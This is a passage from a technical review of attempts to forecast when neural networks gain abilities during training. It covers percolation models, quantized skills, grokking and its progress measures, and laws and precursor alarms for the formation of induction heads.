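To explain the timing of this third change, Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory, a branch of physics and mathematics about when scattered links join into one large cluster. Each entity and each property can be drawn as a dot, with a line between two dots once they have appeared together in training. If the data have linked "man" to both "walk" and "tall", and "lawyer" to "walk", then a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "tall", which is a reason to think that a lawyer can be tall. Such inferences are possible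 only between dots in the same cluster.

Let N_E be the number of entities, N_P the number of properties, and p the probability that a line joins any given pair. An entity then has about pN_P properties, and each of those leads on to about pN_E other entities. A cluster keeps growing if the product of these two numbers is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at

$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_E N_P}}$$

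This is about √(N_E N_P) lines in total. One class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs, but the large cluster forms after about 400 lines, or 0.25 percent of the possible pairs.

Taken literally, that is far too early. The network had probably seen thousands of pairs in each class by the time of the third change, because otherwise memorized pairs could not have brought its accuracy to 15 percent. The change may come later because a network needs to see a pair many times before it can use it. Lubana and colleagues predicted that the training step at which the change occurs should increase in proportion to √(N_E N_P) as the language grows, but they did not try to predict the exact step. Quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of training steps before the change.

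Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and kept the number of entities fixed. As expected, the network learned the grammar and the verbs at the same point as before. In languages with more properties, it improved at matching descriptions later, by about the predicted amount. When they divided the training steps by the square root of the number of properties, the turning points of the curves lined up.

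Unscrambling sentences with descriptions did not follow the prediction. Its arrival shifted in proportion to the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties delayed it by a factor of eight instead of the predicted two. When the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800, this exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for matching descriptions stayed at 0.5. They can't explain the unscrambling result but suspect it involves other mechanisms the network is learning at the same time.

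The agreement for matching descriptions is good evidence for the percolation account, but weaker than a successful forecast would be, because Lubana and colleagues proposed the theory to explain a delay they had already observed. The failure on unscrambling may matter more in practice. Forecasters usually want to predict when a model will be able to do a useful task, and here a theory that worked for the underlying structure was wrong about a task built on it.

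### Looking for discrete skills in language models

The skills in a parity dataset are separate by design. To test whether language models also learn in separate pieces, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. If each token depended on a single quantum, its loss should fall in one step at some model size, and tokens should divide into a high-loss group and a low-loss group. Some tokens did show a single step, but most improved at several sizes, and the losses did not divide into two groups.

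Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, much as many genes influence a person's height. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth learning process might be the simpler explanation. They trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

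They then tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient for each, which measures how the loss on that token changes as each weight changes. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that tokens that rely on the same part of the network should affect the same weights. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of cases where the model had to continue a numbered sequence.

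The sizes of the groups provide a rough test of the theory. Across the first six Pythia models, loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083. If the quantization model is right, a group's size should be proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and found the match encouraging. But that margin is wide enough to include very different predictions. For example, the corrected Chinchilla law of Besiroglu and colleagues has a model-size exponent of 0.35, which implies a power of −1.35, also within the margin.

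The corrected Chinchilla law also conflicts with the simplest version of the quantization model. Given the law's exponent of 0.35 for model size, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.35/1.35, or 0.26, for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. Michaud and colleagues recognize that their model is too simple here. It treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta, whereas developers can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

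*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) dropped the assumption that skills are independent and equally hard. Its approximate rule is that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the skill is needed and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. In the paper's example, raising a number to the eighth power is much easier to learn for a network that can already square, because it only needs to square three times.

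They tested the idea on new kinds of parity puzzle. With 64 unrelated puzzles, the model generally learned the more common ones first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning). When a puzzle combined two separate parities, its loss could fall in two steps with a plateau between them, as Michaud and colleagues had proposed for tokens that depend on several quanta.

The order of learning could also reverse. Minniti and colleagues created pairs of puzzles in which a "child" puzzle built on a "parent" puzzle. When the child puzzles came up 1.1 times as often as the parents, networks learned the parents first. When they came up five times as often, networks learned most of the child puzzles first, without relying on the parents. So even a forecaster with a complete list of skills and their logical prerequisites could get the order wrong.

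Minniti and colleagues next recovered skills from a network without specifying them in advance. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples to turn numerals into English number names. From its checkpoints, they estimated how much each stretch of training had helped each prediction, then split this record into 13 candidate units. Rarer units tended to arrive later, although the procedure did not force this. A second model the researchers built from these units matched the transformer's first choice of word 84.7 percent of the time. This account is fuller than the one the gradient groups provide, but it requires checkpoints from a finished run, so it can explain when skills arrived only after the fact.

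Number naming follows a short, known procedure, and Minniti and colleagues have not tried their method on ordinary text. They do cite two 2026 findings about language models that are consistent with models learning separate skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra split a model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average. Liu and colleagues found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. But as Minniti and colleagues point out, a sudden improvement on a task does not show whether the network has learned one new skill or parts of several.

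### Frequencies, lists and dependencies

To calculate when a language model will acquire a skill, a forecaster would first need to estimate how often the skill would improve the model's predictions. An error in this estimate changes the calculated arrival time by the same factor, so a skill three times rarer than estimated will take three times as long to arrive. Counting how often a task appears in the training data isn't enough, because the skill may also help with other text. Addition, for example, might help a model predict the last line of an invoice or the total in a table of election results, and a search for written-out sums would miss both.

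A forecaster would also need a list of the skills that the ability requires, since one overlooked skill can delay the ability. In a real transformer, that skill may be something no one would think to list, such as an attention pattern that the network has to form before it can use the relevant words. The percolation account similarly requires a count of the entities, properties and classes in the language. Lubana and colleagues had this count for their language, but no one has it for English.

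Dependencies between skills also make it harder to calculate when a skill will arrive. In the parity formula, learning one skill does not speed up learning another, but in language, a skill such as recognizing a noun phrase probably makes many others easier to learn. The wait for a new ability then depends on what the model has already learned, and the value of κ could change several times during training. Minniti and colleagues can define κ, but they had to estimate it for the number-naming network using a crude proxy taken from the finished run.

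The simple rule seems most likely to work for abilities that differ in frequency and little else, such as, perhaps, recalling the capitals of large and small countries. A researcher could record when the model learns the common facts, count how often the rare ones appear, and predict when the model will learn those, without needing a full list of its skills. Lubana and colleagues propose searching public checkpoints, such as Pythia's, for predictable cases, starting with abilities that require a model to learn pieces of knowledge and then combine them in new ways.

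## Delayed generalization in small networks (grokking)

In grokking, a network fits its training examples quickly, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting the new ones right. During the delay, training accuracy is already perfect and test accuracy is flat, so neither curve has a trend to extrapolate.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to do equally well on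 the other half.

The delay before a network generalizes depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations, networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the operation's table had a median delay that grew by 40 to 50 percent for each 1 percent cut in data, while the time needed to fit the training examples did not grow. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, networks did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95 percent of the table. A forecaster therefore has to distinguish runs that will generalize later from runs that won't while both have the same scores.

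### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of all sums modulo 113. It generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

Inside the network, numbers correspond to angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the angles for a and b with the standard trigonometric identities for sums, then scores each candidate answer c by

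$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where the α's are positive weights. Every cosine peaks when c is the right answer. A single slow wave would give neighboring answers almost the same score, but this network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies increased the loss a lot, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 percent.

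### Hidden progress during the wait

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before an ability appears and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues built two from the algorithm they had found. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, and it falls as the circle algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorized answers.

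The two measures divide the run into three stages:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorizes the training examples and the key frequencies play no part.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stay flat.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorized answers fade and test loss suddenly drops.

Weight decay gradually drives the network from memorization to the circle algorithm. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and the circle algorithm gets the training examples right with smaller weights than memorization needs. The algorithm has been forming for thousands of epochs by the time test accuracy jumps.

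This is strong evidence that a flat score can hide steady progress, but it is not a forecast. Both measures require the key frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network and which differ from run to run. Five networks trained on sums modulo 109 had five different sets. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically work in the same order, deriving a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then applying it to earlier checkpoints.

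### Early oscillations and shrinking weights

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for an early sign of grokking that requires no knowledge of the algorithm. They noticed that training loss oscillates in runs that later grok, and measured the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps. When they mapped this strength and the test accuracy at step 10,000 across different learning rates and weight decays, the two maps looked similar. A researcher might therefore be able to abandon unpromising settings after 4 percent of the training.

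The signal indicates whether a run will generalize but not when. The evidence for it is mostly a visual resemblance between maps, with no rate of misses or false alarms. Large learning rates also strengthened the oscillations without producing grokking. To predict timing, Notsawo and colleagues used ordinary trend fitting. On modular addition, the wait beyond a fixed minimum fell as a power of the share of data used for training, with an exponent of 7.73, so 10% more training data roughly halved that extra wait. The exponent was only 1.18 for combining permutations, and a forecaster would have to fit it separately for each task.

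Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, derived a formula for the wait from weight decay. Once a network has memorized its training examples, there is little error left to push the weights around, and weight decay shrinks them at a roughly constant percentage rate. If V is the sum of the squared weights, and generalization comes when V falls to a threshold V*, the wait is

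$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_*}$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and V_mem is the value of V at memorization. Theory for a simpler training algorithm gives κ = 1, but the weights shrink about four times more slowly under the standard algorithm, so the researchers measured κ instead of deriving it. In the configuration they used for calibration, η is 0.001, λ is 1, κ is 0.252, V_mem is about 11,900 and V* is 2,501, so the formula gives a wait of about 3,100 steps.

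With κ and V* fixed from that one configuration, the formula predicted the waits in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7 percent. The longest wait was 41 times the shortest. Waits differ by about 20 percent even between runs with identical settings, so the formula was about as accurate as a forecast from the settings and V_mem could be. It did worse when the task changed, with an average error of 67 percent for sums modulo 53.

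The formula also assumes that the network will generalize. Percentage error is undefined for a run that never does, so the 17.7 percent figure doesn't measure false alarms. False alarms are a problem for other signals too. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracked a measure of curvature that, in one run, began to rise 1,600 steps before generalization. But it also rose 30- to 50-fold in control runs that never generalized, so a rise alone is not enough to predict generalization.

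### Scoring the warnings

Howe applied the tests of a forecast to grokking, using 466 existing runs from companion papers. In some runs, transformers learned modular arithmetic, and in others, simple networks learned to classify handwritten digits. The digit setup was based on *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which showed how to induce grokking on images, language and molecules. Howe had changed the training procedure in many of the runs, which shifted the time of generalization by a factor of up to about 100 and in some cases prevented it.

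*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026), one of the companion papers, illustrates these changes. Howe trained networks on sums modulo 97 and, in some runs, added a second objective that rewarded the network for representing certain sums similarly.

| Training | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| Group sums with the same answer, a + b | 22 of 30 |
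| Group sums with the same difference, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Group sums at random | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary, with weight size copied from "same answer" runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by difference is wrong for the task, but it presumably did no harm because it uses the same kind of angles as addition. Random groups can only be memorized. Every run that generalized had earlier crossed at least one of two thresholds for internal structure, such as having 45 percent of the strength of its number representations in eight frequencies. That supports the mechanism, but crossing the threshold doesn't reliably predict generalization. One stalled run had reached 54 percent on this measure by the end of the budget, with test accuracy of only 28 percent.

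The forecasts worked well when new runs resembled the old ones. On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several signals chosen for their link to the mechanism gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 percent of the delay, on seeds it had not been fitted to. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then registered four predictions about new runs, including some with the weights held at a size not tried before. All four came true, and the median lead was 18,000 steps, above the required 5,200.

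On one set of arithmetic runs, however, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 percent. In some of these runs, the internal structure was complete but something else blocked generalization. These failed runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jumps, so any threshold low enough to give advance warning of the successes also triggered false alarms on the failures.

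Another probe, which did not need the correct answers, initially gave a lead of 34,200 steps. Howe registered a confirmation test, and the probe failed it by raising false alarms on new runs that could not generalize. Without those runs, the probe would have looked like the project's best result. It had largely been detecting whether Howe had altered the training, not whether generalization was approaching. The two are easy to confuse when the alteration also affects which runs succeed.

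### Why a change of recipe broke the quiet alarms

Howe next fitted the forecasters on ordinary runs of the digit task and tested them on runs with altered training. The overall size of the weights, a useful indicator of timing in ordinary runs, now gave a median lead of zero. The combined forecaster also failed. It had kept false alarms low by using context, including the size of the weights, to filter out signs of progress that didn't seem credible. The altered runs held the weights at sizes where ordinary runs never generalize, so the same features that had reduced false alarms now stopped the forecaster from raising an alarm when it should have.

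A simpler probe, which tested only for task structure inside the network, still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps. It used no such context that could skew its results, but it was also prone to false alarms on runs that only looked promising.

To fix this, Howe combined that probe with a rule about weight size derived from the mechanism. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) explains why such a rule can differ from one fitted to ordinary runs. Those runs grok at a characteristic weight size because weight decay brings them there, but networks can generalize above or below it. Holding the weights larger delays generalization, sometimes beyond the end of the experiment. Predicting generalization under a new training recipe therefore requires knowing the range of weight sizes at which it can happen, and a forecaster fitted to ordinary runs captures only where it usually happens.

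With that range as a second condition, the alarm had a median lead of 12,400 steps on the altered runs, or 53 percent of the wait, and missed none of the runs that generalized. This result supports mechanistic models, but the test favored them because the limits of the range came from Howe's companion papers, which had studied the same kinds of alteration. Someone using an unfamiliar recipe would not have those limits, and could not rely on fitted thresholds instead, because these failed to transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction.

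### When examples are always new

Large language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, while the networks here go through a small set of examples thousands of times. To test what difference this makes, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. When they limited the training data to 700 sums, grokking returned. They found the same result on two other tasks.

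The long gap between fitting and generalizing therefore depends on repetition, so forecasts that measure time from memorization are hard to apply to ordinary pretraining. Normalization layers give another reason to doubt that weight size can predict when large models will generalize. Most large models use these layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that one common kind breaks the link between the size of the weights and what the network computes.

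Networks also learned suddenly when their training data did not repeat. When a network trained on endless new sums, its loss still dropped in distinct steps as it learned to produce each digit of the answer. Loss also fell sharply when a network trained on new random sequences learned to continue passages repeated within a sequence. Progress measures could in principle warn of such drops, but Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to find theirs, and those measures apply to one task in small networks. Howe then turned to the repeated-passage ability in language models, where researchers already knew a precursor to watch for.

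## Induction heads: forecasting when a known circuit forms

Language models can usually complete an unfamiliar name if it has already appeared in the document. Much of this ability comes from the induction head, a circuit that researchers have traced in detail. Because they know its parts, they have been able to try trend fitting, theory and direct monitoring as ways to predict when it forms during training.

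### How the circuit works

Suppose that a text contains token A followed by token B, and that A has just appeared again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict B:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position that holds B now also carries the information that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with this information at every earlier position. It matches at B's position, so the head puts most of its attention there and raises the probability that B comes next.

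For example, the surname in "the Dursleys" takes up several tokens. Once the name has appeared, the circuit can predict its last piece, "leys", from the piece before it.

The rule works whatever A and B are, so researchers test it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized facts about language don't help. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on such a sequence, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and makes the attended token more probable. The prefix-matching score measures the first behavior as the average share of the head's attention that goes to the correct position.

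The second head uses the first head's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. This supports a firm prediction that a one-layer transformer of ordinary width will never form the circuit. In GPT-2, however, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different version, which looks up the position of the earlier A and moves one place forward. A monitor that checks only for previous-token heads could miss that version.

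### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed during the same period. The final difference was about the same for small and large models.

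Most new abilities are too small to see in the average loss, but learning to copy produced a visible bump, a short stretch of faster improvement. Repetition is common enough to explain this. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used training text in which 31.7 percent of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same passage. Some predictions also got worse once models had learned to copy. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

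The bump is little use as a warning, because it appears while the heads are forming.

### Copying and few-shot learning

Induction heads would matter more to forecasters if they also explained few-shot prompting. Olsson and colleagues thought these heads might account for most in-context learning, and ran two experiments to test for a causal link.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of the current token and the one before it. This does the previous-token head's job without a separate layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In the second experiment, they removed induction heads from small trained models. This eliminated nearly all in-context learning in attention-only models.

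For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, and some of it came from only 15 checkpoints per model. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that induction heads might form when layers learn to work together in general, in which case other mechanisms would form too. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random tokens and also matched text more abstractly. One attended to the corresponding word when the model translated a sentence, and another attended to earlier lines of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal.

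Later work separated copying from few-shot learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads whose output compactly represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Some of these function-vector heads did not behave as induction heads on random repeated tokens. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

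Much of the conflict with the earlier result comes from the choice of measure. Induction heads had more effect on the loss difference between early and late tokens, while function-vector heads had more effect on few-shot accuracy. Earlier removal experiments had also removed some heads that acted as both types.

In Pythia models, induction heads also formed earlier in training, at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Some function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculated that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared.

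Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea by suppressing copying during training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, removing the reward for copying. Its accuracy on repeated random sequences ended 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether the reduced training signal caused the drop, they also trained a model for 5,000 steps with the loss left out on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. That model scored 93.5 percent on the repetition test, against 93.7 percent for ordinary training and 13.3 percent for the suppressed model.

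They then gave the models 34 few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital. The suppressed model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6. When they removed examples that happened to contain the answer, the suppressed model did better, 22.1 percent to 15.1, and the two models began to improve at about the same point in training. The suppressed model showed no abrupt change.

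The main comparison used one seed per model, and the suppressed model still had a few weak induction heads. Some copying may therefore be necessary for few-shot learning, even though the sharp transition is not. Forecasting when induction heads will form predicts when a model will start copying, and developers should not use it to predict when few-shot abilities in general will appear.

### A law based on batch size and context size

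Published estimates of when induction heads form ranged from 64 million to 3 billion training tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, traced most of this variation to two settings. Context size, C, is the number of tokens in each training sequence. Batch size, B, is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights. The number of updates before induction heads emerge is approximately

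$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, B^0.37 is about 2.79 and C^0.62 is about 73.5. The numerator is about 574,000, so the law gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, for a total of about 46 million tokens.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by 23 percent, but each update uses twice as many tokens, so the heads form after 55 percent more tokens. Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates by 35 percent and increases the number of tokens by 30 percent.

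Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they drew three straight segments through the prefix-matching score over training and took the first bend as the point of emergence. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the law's accuracy, because both numbers contain the product of B and C, which varied greatly between models. Tests on models left out of the fit are a better guide. In five such tests, the law explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in the number of updates before emergence.

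They also trained six of the configurations with three seeds each. The table compares the law with the typical result (the geometric mean).

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, from the law | Updates, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

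The law is roughly right across a 25-fold range, with errors of up to 37 percent. With large batches and long contexts, however, the number of updates seems to fall less than the law predicts. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should have reduced updates by 35 percent but reduced them by only about 11 percent. Pythia, with a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, fits this pattern. The law predicts that induction heads form after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens, but Howe found that Pythia models still had almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens. Frontier developers use large batches and long contexts, so the law's accuracy at this end of the range matters most to them.

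Model size had no detectable effect on timing (p = 0.966), but the estimate is compatible with a tenfold increase in size speeding up or delaying emergence by about a quarter to a third. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models, whose public checkpoints near the transition are a factor of two apart in tokens, which would hide a modest difference. Still, it is unusual for an ability to arrive at nearly the same time in models of such different sizes, and a developer could measure that timing in a small model.

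The law is a curve fit whose exponents come from a regression. Knowledge of the circuit helped Aoyama and colleagues choose to vary context length, since a longer context contains more repeated pairs for an induction head to use. The idea of varying batch size came from an earlier experiment. They interpret the formula as a count of updates, weighted by how much text each update contains. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports steady accumulation. It found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, with no cluster near the transition. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the training samples in a window around the transition.

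### When no induction head forms

The law assumes that the heads will form eventually. To find out when they don't, Aoyama and colleagues generated text with controlled amounts of repetition. They varied two quantities:

- frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred earlier in the same sequence
- reliability, the probability that such a token is followed by the same token as before

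In the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

Sixty small models, one for each combination of settings, divided fairly cleanly into those with induction heads and those without. The fitted boundary is

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

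Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.37 to form at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than the amount of repetition. The heads formed with frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although 9 percent of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because the circuit copies what came next last time, which is a bad strategy if it is usually wrong.

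Models trained on ordinary web text with context sizes of 4, 8 and 16 never formed induction heads. More than 95 percent of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens. For longer contexts, reducing the share of passages with repetition made the heads develop more slowly and end up weaker, but did not significantly affect when they began to form.

Repetition alone did not always produce induction heads. In invented languages where each token was chosen independently of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Some models trained on these languages still improved on other measures of copying, which Aoyama and colleagues could not explain. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only in a language that also had word categories and a few very common words, as natural languages do.

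### What theory predicts about timing

Theorists have derived the timing from the equations of training, but only for simplified networks. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer transformer that sees N pairs of items and labels, then has to give the label for one of the items. They proved that, starting from zero weights, training changes the network in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, three of these were enough to form an induction head:

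1. the final layer outputs whatever the second attention layer retrieves
2. the second attention layer finds the label whose item matches the query
3. the first attention layer links each label to the item before it

For a version with only these three parameters, they proved that the steps emerge in this order and that the total time grows as N², so doubling the context length quadruples it. The second step is slow because the untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly, which makes the signal linking a label to its item about 1/N as strong as it will be later.

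Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyzed an even simpler task, in which a model must learn to attend to one relevant token. In their theory, the time the model takes to learn this is roughly proportional to sequence length, and repeating the relevant token B times divides that time by about B. A real two-layer transformer showed the same tendencies, but its learning time grew as the 0.80 power of sequence length, and the exponents changed with the architecture and the training algorithm.

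Both theories predict that longer contexts delay the circuit, but the law fitted to natural text predicts that it forms earlier, at least when measured in updates. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context puts more tokens and more repetition into each update, which helps, but also adds wrong positions that the head could attend to. The theoretical tasks isolate this last effect. If the first two effects level off in long contexts, the third could eventually dominate and reverse the trend. Aoyama and colleagues saw hints of such a reversal with a batch size of 128. Their law would then hold only for shorter contexts.

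The order of events also differs, because the step that resembles a previous-token head emerges last in the simplified network but came first in the language models that Howe examined. Howe's forecasts depend on it coming first. An exact derivation for a simplified network can therefore be a poor guide to which part of a circuit a developer should watch.

### A separate forecast for each run

Unlike the batch-and-context law, which gives the same forecast for every seed, Howe's precursor alarm gives a separate forecast for each run. Howe developed it on 30 two-layer transformers trained on an invented language. Each sequence could contain repeated passages at varying distances, so a model could not learn to copy from a fixed number of tokens back. Howe counted the ability as present once the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats (about seven times as much probability on the right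 token) at two evaluations in a row.

The runs reached that point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm triggered when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10, which happened 825 to 1,125 steps before the ability appeared. Howe's rule uses the median lead of 975 steps. The best loss threshold ranked the runs just as well, but at least one run crossed it only after the ability had appeared.

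In these runs, a small early improvement in copying had almost no correlation with the timing of the jump (−0.03). The state of the circuit predicted the jump better than early signs of copying did.

Howe measured the forecast errors on 15 of the runs and used them to set an interval 300 steps wide. This interval contained the true step in all 15 of the other runs. The true steps across all the runs spanned 1,750 steps, so the alarm removed most of the uncertainty that a single forecast for all seeds would have left.

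Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new runs. The first blind test used wider models and a language with less repetition. All ten events fell inside the interval, and Howe had set the passing mark at seven. The second blind test used a new language, and nine of ten events fell inside the interval. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each included only three runs in which the ability could not form.

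### Blocked runs and a harder language

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models in which the ability could not form. Ten used the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

This result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because previous-token heads never formed. Howe had expected them to form even without repetition, which would have tested whether the alarm would distinguish the precursor from the ability. But the model could predict each next token from the current one alone, so attending to the token before it didn't improve its predictions. False alarms had ruined otherwise promising signals in the grokking experiments, so Howe designed a language in which false alarms were likely.

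In the new language, the next token also depended on the previous one, so previous-token heads were useful even without induction. Howe again trained ten runs in which induction could not develop. The alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, though it had looked almost perfect in the first language.

A combined rule, which Howe had set in advance, avoided this problem by requiring two signals at the same evaluation, a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability did arrive, it correctly ranked the runs by when it arrived, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early copying alone had also raised false alarms in the harder language, in two of ten runs. A previous-token head can form for other reasons, and copying can improve briefly without the circuit, but the two are unlikely to appear together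 by chance.

Across the project, the appropriate version of the alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. Even if those runs are treated as a single random sample, this result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 9 percent. The runs also cover only the kinds of failure that Howe thought to create.

### From a fixed delay to a multiplier

As Howe suspected, the 975-step delay did not hold under other training settings. It became 2.27 times as long when the learning rate was halved and 2.35 times as long when the batch size was halved. The first two blind tests had succeeded partly because their changes left the overall pace of training about the same.

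Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the journey, a median of 84.3 percent of the way to the event. Turned around, this gives

$$t_{\text{event}}\approx 1.19\times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, and the interval runs from 5,550 to 6,800.

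Because this rule came from existing data, Howe froze it and tested it on five new runs with a learning rate not used before. All five events fell inside the interval, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step. The multiplier therefore still worked at the new learning rate, where the fixed delay would have failed.

For an alarm at step 5,500, the multiplier gives an interval 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed delay. The original 30 runs differed by at most 1,750 steps, so the multiplier's interval is too wide to distinguish much between seeds. Its single best estimate was more accurate in the blind test than this width suggests, but five runs are too few to justify a narrower interval.

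Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84 percent. Howe guesses that parts of the network compete for the same training signal, which delays both the precursor and the ability. Until someone derives the number, the rule combines a mechanistic signal with a fitted trend, and the fraction might differ for another circuit.

### Larger models and other abilities

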